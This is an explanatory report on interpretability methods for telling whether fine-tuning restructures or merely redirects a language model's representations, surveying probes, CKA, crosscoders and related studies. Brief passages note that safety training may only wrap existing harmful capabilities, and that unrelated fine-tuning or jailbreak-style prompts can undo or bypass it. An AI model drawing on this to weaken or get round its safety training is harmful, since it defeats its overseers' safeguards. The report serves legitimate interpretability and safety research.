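# Predicting whether training data will restructure or merely redirect a model's representations

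## Restructuring and redirection defined

Further training on new data can change a neural network in two ways, which often occur together. Restructuring changes how the network encodes its inputs. Redirection leaves the encoding alone and changes which parts of it drive the output. The two can look identical from outside because both change the network's answers. They affect the network's other abilities differently, though, so it is useful to predict which to expect before training on a new dataset.

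### Networks, representations and readouts

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights through a procedure called gradient descent. At each step, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on some training examples, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

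A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for it, one per unit. This list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as the presence of yellow in a picture. Features often correspond to directions in the space, so that the yellower a picture is, the further its point lies along the "yellow" direction. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) write a layer's activity as a sum, a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …, where φ₁ is the direction of feature 1 and f₁(x) measures how strongly input x shows that feature. The readout is the later part of the network, which turns the representation into an output. In the simplest case it is a single weighted sum.

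The idea that features are directions is a working assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The assumption has known exceptions. For example, language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text) encode the days of the week around a circle.

Most current models learn in stages. In the first, pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a narrower dataset to teach a particular task, a style of answering or, in safety training, the refusal of harmful requests. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the model already has many features.

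Further training can also make a network lose much of what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) trace its history in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that simple networks trained on one set of data and then on a separate one drastically forgot the first, even after little training on the second. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

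Forgetting in this sense refers to a network's outputs. The network may fail at an old task because its encoding has lost information the task needs, or because its readout no longer uses information the encoding still contains.

### The test, and a toy case

Redirection is enough if a change in the readout alone could produce the new behaviour from existing features, with the representation held fixed. Otherwise, the representation has to be restructured.

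Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and a readout computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. The layer encodes input A as (1, 0) and input C as (0, 1). With weights (1, −1), the output is +1 for A and −1 for C. If new training data reverse these target outputs, changing the weights to (−1, 1) produces them without changing either encoding.

The next example starts from the original weights and adds an input B, which the layer also encodes as (1, 0). The new targets are +1 for A and −1 for B, but the output is w₁ for both, whatever the weights are. A more complex readout would not help, since any function returns the same value for the same input. If training minimises the squared error, the best output is 0 for both, which matches neither target.

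One solution is to add a feature. A third unit that is active for B and silent for A and C changes the encodings to (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Readout weights of (1, −1, −2) then give the right answers for A and B and keep C at −1. The other solution is to rearrange the existing encodings. The layer could move B to (0, 1), where C already is, and the old weights would give the right answers without any change. But B and C would then have the same encoding, so no readout could separate them if a later task required it.

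Fine-tuning can, in principle, add a new feature while leaving the old ones in place. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer that has already learned m features and has a spare hidden unit with very small weights. The new task needs those m features and one more. In their setting, units with smaller weights change direction faster, so the spare unit turns toward the missing feature while the old ones stay where they were. The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to the size of the input and does not depend on m; from a random start, the same number is not enough. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles to one another and that the readout adapts infinitely faster than the hidden layer, conditions much simpler than those of any real fine-tuning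 run. Even in this setting, the readout's weights on the old features change, at first compensating for the missing feature and settling at their proper values only once the network has learned that feature.

Rearrangement takes more forms. In Masip and colleagues' account, further training can rotate a feature's direction or scale it up or down. Rotation towards another feature creates overlap, and shrinking makes the feature fade. They measure how cleanly a layer encodes a feature by its allocated capacity, which is the fourth power of the length of φᵢ divided by the sum of the squared dot products of φᵢ with every feature direction in the layer, including itself. For two features of equal strength, this equals 1/(1 + c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. The capacity is 1 when they are at right angles, two thirds at 45 degrees, and one half when they coincide, as A and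 B did.

A feature's direction can also turn without any loss of capacity. The old readout then picks up the wrong signal, but refitting it restores performance. No later layer can restore lost capacity. Masip and colleagues tested this kind of repair on an image classifier trained on five tasks in turn, rebuilding each task's readout from the features' new directions. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others, so fading was probably the main cause of the decline. The experiment was small, and they call the result preliminary.

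### What the verdict depends on

The readout is everything downstream of the chosen layer, so the boundary between encoding and readout depends on which layer one chooses. If fine-tuning alters only the ninth layer of twelve, the change counts as pure redirection when measured at layer eight but as restructuring when measured at layer nine.

The choice of layer matters because late layers discard information that the pretraining task did not need, so a distinction missing from the last layer may still be readable from earlier ones. In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) transferred image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to 19 new tasks with 1,000 training examples each. On tasks very different from ImageNet, a linear readout from the last layer alone did worse than fine-tuning the whole network. A linear readout from selected features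 across all layers matched full fine-tuning on average, with the pretrained weights unchanged.

The kind of readout matters as much, because the test can't distinguish restructuring from redirection if the readout is unlimited. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the word encodings of language models such as BERT hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, so a sufficiently powerful readout could recover anything from them that it could recover from the sentence. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for standard language models, two different prompts almost surely never receive the same representation, before or after training. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none that shared a representation. The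 case of A and B therefore almost surely never arises between whole prompts in such a model.

But it nearly arises in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, where the closest pair they found lay 0.001 apart. If B is at (1, 0.001) in the toy case, a weighted sum with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2,000 can separate it from A. The output for C is then −2,000, and a disturbance of 0.001 in the second unit is enough to turn A's answer into B's. Nobody would want a readout that sensitive, and a training run of ordinary length would be unlikely to produce it.

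So the test is informative only if the readout is restricted, usually to a linear one. A linear probe, a simple classifier or regression fitted to a representation, shows which properties a linear readout could use. It can miss properties that a non-linear readout could use. For example, if four inputs lie at the corners of a square, no linear readout can separate one diagonal pair from the other, but a readout with a small hidden layer can. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) quantifies the gap between what linear and non-linear readouts can recover.

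Even with the layer and readout fixed, the answer can depend on how one describes the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to classify pieces as black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes trained to classify them as "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99 per cent. The network already contained the information about the board, but encoded it by whose piece was on each square rather than by colour.

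Finally, restructuring comes in degrees. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes tiny, mild and strong adaptation of features during fine-tuning, and the longer the readout is trained alone first, the less the features move later. How large a change looks also depends on how it is measured, and comparing raw activity alone can make it look negligible. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activity before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. When the same activity was broken down by a sparse autoencoder (a tool that rewrites it as a long list of features, few of them active at once), the similarity was as low as 0.557.

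### Required and actual restructuring

The test establishes what the data requires, but it does not settle what training will do. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights at once, even when changing the readout alone would be enough.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference between restructuring and redirection. The researchers added a new linear readout to image models that already had good features, then trained either the readout alone or the whole network. The new readout starts out random, so when the whole network is trained, its early errors change the features as well as the readout. Features shift for inputs like the training examples and much less for other inputs, and the readout ends up fitted to the shifted features. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more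 accurate than readout-only training on familiar kinds of input (85 per cent against 83) but less accurate on unfamiliar kinds (59 per cent against 66). Training the readout first and then the whole network made the features move 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning did, and was more accurate than either method on both kinds of input.

That two-step recipe suits data that existing features can handle. In Boursier and Flammarion's setting, where a feature is missing, it leaves a residual error. A practitioner would therefore have to know whether existing features are enough before choosing a method.

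Restructuring can also happen late in fine-tuning, without anything in the data requiring it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the dropped rules but went on encoding them correctly for far longer. The encoding eventually decayed because noise accumulated in the weight updates. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show in a simple linear model that the scale of the starting weights also determines how far fine-tuning reuses old features and how far it learns new ones. The outcomes range from "lazy" training, in which features hardly move, to "rich" training, in which they do.

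Conversely, data can require a new feature that training never adds, most clearly when the encoder is frozen. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) treats the resulting error as leakage from relevant directions that the encoder left out, which full fine-tuning may reduce by rotating the encoder to include them.

The difference between restructuring and redirection matters for generalisation, as when Kumar and colleagues' models lost seven points on unfamiliar inputs. It also matters for forgetting, because it affects how easily a model can recover an old skill. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model of English and French on English alone, it quickly stopped writing French. Renewed exposure restored the language immediately while the model's encoding of French was intact, but relearning was much harder once that encoding had decayed.

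Easy recovery is useful when a model has lost a skill such as French, but safety training is meant to make harmful behaviour hard to recover. If safety training only redirects the model, whatever supported the harmful behaviour is still encoded and available to the next round of training. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over old capabilities, and warns that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for something that looks unrelated.

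## Measuring which of the two has happened

Anyone who has kept the pretrained weights can run the same inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the activations layer by layer. Each of the many ways to compare them misses some kind of change, so someone relying on a single score can mistake redirection for restructuring, or the reverse.

### Probes before and after training

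A researcher who has fitted a linear probe to the pretrained model can apply that probe unchanged after fine-tuning and also fit a new one. If the old probe still works, the feature's direction has stayed the same. If only the new probe works, the direction has changed. If neither works, the feature has become weaker or now overlaps with others.

Probes cover only the properties a researcher thought to test. A probe is also a small trained model itself, and even random weights pass on some information about the input, so it can score above zero on an untrained network. A fair test therefore also runs the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. A high score doesn't show that the model uses the property. A linear probe may also score low only because the encoding is not linear. In a study of new cities, for example, linear probes missed part of what the model had encoded.

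Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, studied six kinds of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people rated higher. Before and after training, they fitted new probes to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Two methods made this easier and two made little difference. The other two, DPO and ORPO, made it harder in two of the three models. But on a conversation test graded by another model, Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 6.33 to 6.45 after DPO and fell to 2.12 after ORPO. A falling probe score is therefore a poor guide to how the model's answers have changed.

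### Comparing the whole arrangement

CKA needs no named property. It scores how similarly a layer arranges the same inputs before and after training. Let X hold the activity before training, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y hold the activity afterwards. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

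The toy layer from the previous section encodes inputs A and B as (1, 0) and C as (0, 1). Suppose training moves B to (0, 1), the same point as C. After subtracting the means, we get rows (1/3, −1/3), (1/3, −1/3) and (−2/3, 2/3) for X, and (2/3, −2/3), (−1/3, 1/3) and (−1/3, 1/3) for Y. Every entry of YᵀX is 1/3 or −1/3, so the numerator is 4/9. Every entry of XᵀX and YᵀY is 2/3 or −2/3, so each has size 4/3. CKA is therefore (4/9) / (16/9), or 0.25.

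The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a layer's activity occupies. It equals (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the activity's principal axes. Two axes with equal variance give 2, while variances of 3 and 1 give 1.6. The effective number of shared dimensions estimates how many of these dimensions two versions of a layer have in common. If a layer spreads its activity evenly over ten dimensions before training and over four of the same ten afterwards, the participation ratio falls from 10 to 4 and the number of shared dimensions is 4. If the four dimensions were all new, the ratio would still fall to 4, but the number of shared dimensions would be 0.

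Persistent homology describes the shape of the cloud of points that a set of inputs forms. The method joins every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. As it increases, separate clumps merge, and loops form and later fill in. A "barcode" lists the distances at which each clump or loop appears and disappears, so comparing two barcodes shows how much the shape has changed.

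The table applies these measures to four changes in the toy case. The old readout gives +1 for A and B and −1 for C.

| Change | CKA | Participation ratio | Distances at which points join | Old readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the readout changes | 1 | stays at 1 | 0 and 1.41, as before | would still be right |
| The two units swap roles | 1 | stays at 1 | 0 and 1.41, as before | wrong for all three inputs |
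| A third unit responds to B | 0.92 | rises to 1.5 | 1 and 1.41 | still right |
| B moves on top of C | 0.25 | stays at 1 | 0 and 1.41, as before | wrong for B |

No column separates all four cases. CKA ignores rotations of the whole space, so it stays at 1 when the units swap roles. It also changes very little when the new feature appears. If the third unit responded to B with a strength of 0.1 instead of 1, CKA would be 0.99999, although a readout could still distinguish A from B with a weight of −20 on that unit. The barcode does not change when B moves onto C, because it carries no labels and there are still two points in one place and one point elsewhere.

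CKA and the participation ratio both give most weight to the directions along which activity varies most, which are not always the directions a model relies on. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo-2-7B in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. The model answered 97 per cent of a set of science questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 15.5 per cent when they kept only the ten directions of greatest variance, but was 96.6 per cent when they removed only those ten. Fine-tuning could therefore alter a large part of what a model uses without changing CKA much.

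Li and colleagues also tracked a count of dimensions similar to the participation ratio, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of variance along axis i. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the count rose while the model learned from example answers and then from preferences, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They call their findings mainly correlational. A rising count could mean that the model gained new features or that weak existing ones grew stronger.

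The two dimension counts are more informative together. Anguita and colleagues used them to identify an intermediate case, in which a network reuses only a useful subset of its old features. The participation ratio then falls, and the number of shared dimensions roughly equals the new ratio, because nearly all the remaining dimensions were there before. They found this pattern in the last layer of an image network pretrained on 98 categories and fine-tuned on two more, and it became clearer as they scaled down certain weights.

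Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, followed four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. At each checkpoint they built a cloud of points from the model's activity on 750 prompts. The cloud's shape changed fastest early on, at around step 20 in Gemma-3-1B, and then settled. The three models without earlier instruction training refused about 2 to 3 per cent of harmful requests throughout, so the refusal rate alone would not have revealed any change, although their output probabilities did shift. Simpler statistics, such as the drift of the cloud's centre, also picked up the early burst but returned to their baseline sooner. The extra sensitivity of persistent homology helps in deciding when to look more closely, but the method does not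 show which features changed.

### When CKA and probes seem to disagree

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small language models on Wikipedia and then fine-tuned them on questions about who did what to whom. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model has to mark the words "the dog". Before any fine-tuning on the task, linear probes on the pretrained layers already reached an F1 of 10 to 26 per cent (F1 measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones), and Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that pretraining had already encoded the roles. Fine-tuning then changed the early layers little, but in deeper layers CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49, which on its own looks like heavy restructuring.

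The two results are compatible. CKA responds to every change in a layer, including the loss of information unrelated to roles, while the probes tested only roles. The two measures also used different data. The CKA calculation averaged activity over all the words of an input, whereas the probes had to pick out particular words.

The probe result is weak evidence, though, because each probe had only 500 training examples and the study gives no score for the same probes on an untrained network. In a separate experiment with more training data, otherwise untrained networks reached 24 to 26 per cent after the researchers trained the word embeddings (the list of numbers that stands for each word at the input) and the output layer. Those figures are not directly comparable with the probe scores, but they show how well a network can do without any learned features in between. Probes on the embeddings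 alone, where the model has not yet related the words to one another, scored about 10 points lower than probes on later layers. This supports the probe result, but an untrained network's later layers also combine information from different words, so the comparison does not replace the missing test on an untrained network.

The larger experiment did include that control. Pretrained models with frozen layers scored 36 to 45 per cent, 12 to 19 points above the untrained ones. But the word embeddings were still being trained, and a probe should leave them fixed. With the embeddings frozen too, apart from one separator symbol, the advantage shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models and was not statistically significant in the two smaller ones. Full fine-tuning of the larger models reached 64 and 66 per cent, more than 30 points higher. So the larger models' pretrained layers held a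 little linearly readable role information, but most of the improvement required changes to the model before the readout. Applying the original probes to the fine-tuned layers would have shown whether the role features had moved or whether CKA fell for other reasons.

### Crosscoders and false new features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both versions of a model at once, and it finds features without anyone having to name them first. For each input, it computes one list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and reconstructs each model's activity from that list using a separate set of directions. If a feature's two directions are about equally long, the models share it, and if its direction in the pretrained model has almost no length, the feature looks new.

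*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these features are wrongly identified as new. The researchers traced the errors to the penalty that keeps the list of active features short, which multiplies each feature's strength by the summed lengths of its two directions. If a feature is present but weaker in the pretrained model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The penalty is also no higher when a shared feature is split into one entry for each model, so the crosscoder may list the same feature once as lost and once as new. The researchers found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

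A check called Latent Scaling finds the multiple of a supposedly new feature's direction that best fits the pretrained model's activity, then does the same for the fine-tuned model. Dividing the first multiple by the second gives a value near 0 if the pretrained model lacks the feature and near 1 if the feature is equally strong in both models. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with a chat-tuned version, the standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, and most of them failed the check.

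The proposed correction, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs. Most of the features it listed as new passed, and they also mattered for behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked them by how specific they were to the chat model, added either the top or the bottom half to the pretrained model's activity, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of responses, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, against 6 per cent for the bottom half. The same ranking was useless in the standard crosscoder.

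A crosscoder still can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now responds to different inputs, because it computes a single strength for each feature, shared by both models. This limitation is serious here, and Minder and colleagues leave it as an open problem. Their dictionary was also incomplete, since using all its features closed only 59 per cent of the gap over full responses.

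Fine-tuning on a very narrow dataset causes the opposite error, in which a crosscoder overlooks a real difference between the two models. The changes are so small that the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features on what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term for the difference itself and reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that are not shared. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, this method found directions that strengthened or suppressed the trained behaviour when added or subtracted. Because so much of the dictionary is reserved for differences, a feature's place in the unshared part is not good evidence that it is new, and Latent Scaling would still be a sensible check. The paper also describes adding the direction to the pretrained model. If the behaviour appears there, the later layers could already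 act on that direction, although the model may never have produced the direction unaided.

Other work extends the method to new comparisons. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares a base model with versions tuned on examples or by reinforcement learning, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares unrelated models such as Llama and Qwen. Sinha and colleagues classify each shared feature as preserved, amplified, attenuated or "redirected", based on the lengths of its two directions and the angle between them. A "redirected" feature is one whose direction has turned, which counts as restructuring in this report. In their analysis, DPO mostly turned shared features and ORPO mostly weakened them.

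Sinha and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on each starting model and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions, much like reusing an old probe. The feature they followed became much weaker after ORPO in two of the three model families. Sinha and colleagues report training these autoencoders on only 200,000 tokens (pieces of text about a word long), a thousandth of what Kassem and colleagues used, so this result deserves less weight than the probe results.

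### Weight change, single responses and relearning

The distance between the old and new weights is easy to compute but is a poor guide to the kind of change. In the toy case, reversing the readout from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) moves the weights by 2.8 without changing any encoding. A spare unit with tiny weights, like the one in Boursier and Flammarion's proof, can turn towards a new feature while its weights barely move. In the models that Malhotra and colleagues followed, the representations changed shape even though the original weights were frozen and training could adjust only a small set of added ones. Knowing where the weights changed is more useful, because a layer's representation stays the same if none of the weights up to that layer change.

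TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, estimates how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, run a prompt through the fine-tuned model and, at each layer, give the same incoming activity to the matching layer of the pretrained model. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining part, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning part. Adding up each part over all layers for the last token gives two totals, P and F, and

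TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖),

where ‖·‖ is here the sum of absolute values. The result lies between 0 and 1. It was higher for chat transcripts than for web text in most of the nine models tested, and generally lower for prompts that got past a model's safety training.

Comparing only the two models' final activity can give a different result from TuCo. As Nuti and colleagues put more examples of refusals before a harmless question, the difference in final activity at first shrank while TuCo grew, so fine-tuning was contributing more inside the network. Because each pair of layers receives the same input, TuCo also distinguishes a layer that computes something different from one that only receives different activity from earlier layers. But it measures only the size of fine-tuning's contribution, so a high value could result from either redirection or restructuring.

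One behavioural test measures relearning speed by fine-tuning a copy of the model on an old task and counting the examples it needs to recover. Quick recovery suggests that the encoding is intact, as it was when Luo and colleagues' bilingual model easily regained its French. The test doesn't require researchers to name a feature or choose a layer. However, some skills are quick to learn from scratch, so the count means little unless it is compared with the count for a similar model that never had the skill.

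### A combination of measures

The most direct test of redirection is to feed the pretrained model's activations at a chosen layer into the fine-tuned model's later layers. If the new behaviour appears, the old representation was enough to support it. Minder and colleagues used this swap as the baseline for their feature experiments. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the resulting predictions still differed clearly from the chat model's. A failed swap does not prove that the data required restructuring, because the later layers may have adapted to features whose directions rotated. Applying probes trained on the pretrained model to the fine-tuned model helps to distinguish rotation from restructuring.

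A reasonable procedure is to run the swap at several layers, along with probes for the new distinction and a few old properties, using an untrained network as a control for each probe. CKA and the two dimension counts can then show whether anything else has changed, relative to a baseline such as a copy of the model trained for equally long on more of its pretraining data. If they show a change that the probes don't account for, a BatchTopK crosscoder with Latent Scaling can help identify features to examine. Repeating the measurements at several checkpoints is useful because behaviour and representations can change at different times. None of the studies above ran all of these tests on one model, so the patterns below are inferred from how the measures work and have not been tested as a set.

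| Outcome | Probe for the new distinction | Probes for old properties | CKA and participation ratio | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | works before training | old probes still work | CKA near 1, ratio steady | new behaviour appears |
| New feature added | works only after training | old probes still work | CKA near 1 or slightly lower, ratio may rise | new behaviour missing |
| Features turned | may work before training | old probes fail, new ones work | CKA near 1 if all turn together, otherwise lower | usually fails |
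| Features faded or overlapping | may work before training | some new probes fail too | CKA usually lower, ratio steady or lower | fails if the new behaviour depends on the overlap |

Relearning should be quick in the first three cases and slow in the last. When the measures conflict, the swap and the probes should count more than CKA, because they test what a readout can do with the representation. A run may also match different rows at different layers, as the semantic-role models probably did, with early layers that barely moved and late layers that changed a lot.

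## What fine-tuning usually does

Most researchers who have compared models' internals before and after fine-tuning report that the fine-tuned model still relies largely on features from pretraining. Redirection is therefore the better default prediction when nothing else is known about a dataset. How much confidence that prediction deserves depends on which tasks the researchers chose and what their methods could detect.

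### The wrapper claim

The best-known version of this view is the "wrapper" argument of Jain and colleagues. They define a model as having a capability if a linear readout from some layer gives the right answers, regardless of what the model itself outputs.

They used artificial tasks to know exactly what the models had learned in pretraining. In the main experiment, a small language model first learned to count a chosen letter in a string, usually "a" but sometimes "b". Fine-tuning then trained it to count only "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could find the answer by counting "a" and adding one. This would be the simplest kind of wrapper, a small extra step added after an unchanged feature.

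The old ability was easy to recover. In models that had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate (the size of each training step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored accurate counting of "a" and made the counting of "b" worse. In most conditions, linear probes could read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the original. Retraining on the old task restored the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, provided that counting "b" had been reasonably common in pretraining. A comparison model that had learned to count only "b" needed 4,500 steps to learn to count "a".

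The results were weaker when only one pretraining example in a thousand involved counting "b"s. Recovery then took about 3,000 steps, not much faster than in the comparison model. These models also had the clearest wrappers, and their fine-tuning had partly failed, since they did badly on strings where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. They learned to count "b"s properly only with a learning rate ten times higher and a less reliable shortcut. At that learning rate, it was also harder to read the number of "a"s with probes, so the conditions that let these models learn a nearly new skill also disturbed the old one.

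Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on models that write short children's stories. Pretraining had included stories with a plot twist, and fine-tuning taught the models to leave twists out. The fairest comparison is between the two fine-tuning runs that cut twists to 12 per cent of stories and a control model that started at 12 per cent because its pretraining had contained no twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the two fine-tuned models included twists in 56 and 44 per cent of stories, and the control did so in 31 per cent. The ability to write twists had survived fine-tuning, although the control wasn't far behind.

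### Reuse in ordinary language models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The researchers found 72 attention heads, which move information between words, responsible for this task in the original model. With all other heads neutralised, these 72 matched the full model's accuracy of 66 per cent. The table shows how the same 72 heads performed in the fine-tuned versions.

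| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Original 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

They then ran the original and the arithmetic-tuned models on the same text and copied the output of selected heads from the tuned models into the original. Replacing the output of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise the original to the tuned models' accuracy. Fine-tuning had therefore improved the signal from these heads, and the original's later layers could already use the improved version. This is technically a change in the encoding, but a mild one that keeps the old format.

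A new search in the two arithmetic-tuned models found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. The added heads served the same functions as the old ones. Fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism, as the paper's title says, but also more than doubled the number of heads involved.

Llama-7B could already do the box task two-thirds of the time, but *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) used a task that GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, was unlikely to have seen. In the original neuroscience experiment, an animal sees moving coloured dots and responds to either their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. Lin turned each trial into text, with numbers for the strength of the evidence, and the model had to answer "Choose left" or "Choose right". A copy of GPT-2 trained from scratch needed ten times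 as many examples as the pretrained one to reach the same accuracy.

Lin also switched off the attention heads one at a time. The fine-tuned model depended mostly on heads in later layers, while the one trained from scratch depended on first-layer heads that attended to the numbers. Lin suggests that the later heads developed during pretraining for general language use. The evidence is indirect. The heads' attention patterns look generic, and the same heads in the model trained from scratch lack these patterns. The tenfold saving shows that pretraining helped, but it could have helped by making new features quicker to learn. Lin acknowledges that the study covers one task and is largely qualitative.

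*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of redirection. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned version often backtracks, writing "Wait" and trying another approach. The researchers gave both models the same reasoning texts and recorded the activity at layer 10 shortly before each backtrack. Subtracting the average activity from these recordings gave one direction for each model. Adding the original model's direction to the fine-tuned model's activity made it backtrack more, about as effectively as adding the fine-tuned model's own direction. Neither direction made the original model backtrack, so fine-tuning had apparently given a new effect to a direction that already existed.

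The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of 42 degrees, so the direction may have changed considerably. The direction was also active in much ordinary text and did not reliably predict backtracking. Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say they found only one component of the mechanism.

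### How far these studies support the default

The choice of tasks in these studies favours reuse, because Jain and colleagues pretrained their models on counting before fine-tuning them to count, and Prakash and colleagues studied an ability that the original model already had. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier work in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, and chose arithmetic tasks that their models initially did badly. They tracked which components of Pythia-1.4B contributed to the answers and which connections between them mattered. The connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components, which stayed largely the same. Most of these changes were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers changed very little.

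Wang and colleagues describe the result as a new circuit. In this report's terms, the result is ambiguous, because a changed connection could mean that a component now uses a different existing feature or that it receives a new one. The result does rule out the simplest wrapper, a small addition at the end of an otherwise unchanged process. Griffiths and Musolesi's semantic-role models are also evidence against such a wrapper, since most of their improvement required changes before the readout.

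Finding that a tuned model uses an old feature also doesn't show that fine-tuning built nothing new. Ward and colleagues' direction comes from layer 10 of 32, and the later layers that turn it into backtracking could contain many new features. A method that starts from the original model's features tends to find those features again. Prakash and colleagues found the extra heads only because they repeated the search in the tuned models.

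### Does reinforcement learning build new abilities?

Ward and colleagues' model learned to reason by imitation, but many other reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Such a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Since every successful attempt comes from the model itself, it is not obvious that this training can add anything new.

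Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't increase a model's reasoning capacity. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time therefore has a 92 per cent chance of solving it within 128 attempts.

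The models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve.

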